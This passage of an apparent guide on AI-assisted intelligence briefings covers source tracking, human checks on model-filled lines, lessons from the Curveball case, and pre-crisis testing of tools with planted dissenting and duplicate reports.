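- how many separate origins support the main claim
- the exact hedge used by the original source
- when each key figure was current
- what has changed since the last edition
- what nobody has been able to check

Someone has to check the lines, because a model may fill an empty one with something plausible. One person should read the contrary reports and any report that the draft doesn't cite. A second person, who hasn't seen the draft, can write the line on disagreement directly from the reports.

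The source list remains useful after the briefing goes out. The WMD Commission found that information from a known fabricator stayed in circulation partly because the agencies had no uniform rule for recalling reports. Serious doubts about the informant Curveball also did not reach Secretary of State Colin Powell before his speech to the United Nations. If every sentence in a briefing names its source, a desk that later learns a witness lied can find the affected sentences and send a correction.

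Safeguards such as training a model, validating an automatic checker and comparing prompts take days or weeks, so they should be done before a crisis. An office can also rate its tool in advance with the *Multisource AI Scorecard Table for System Evaluation* (2021), which scores AI systems from 0 to 3 on each of the nine tradecraft standards in Directive 203. Kumar recommends testing tools on past emergencies and comparing their figures with official reports from the same day. This test would be more useful if the office also planted one dissenting report and two reworded copies among the old reports, then counted how many briefings mention the dissent and how many treat the copies as confirmation.
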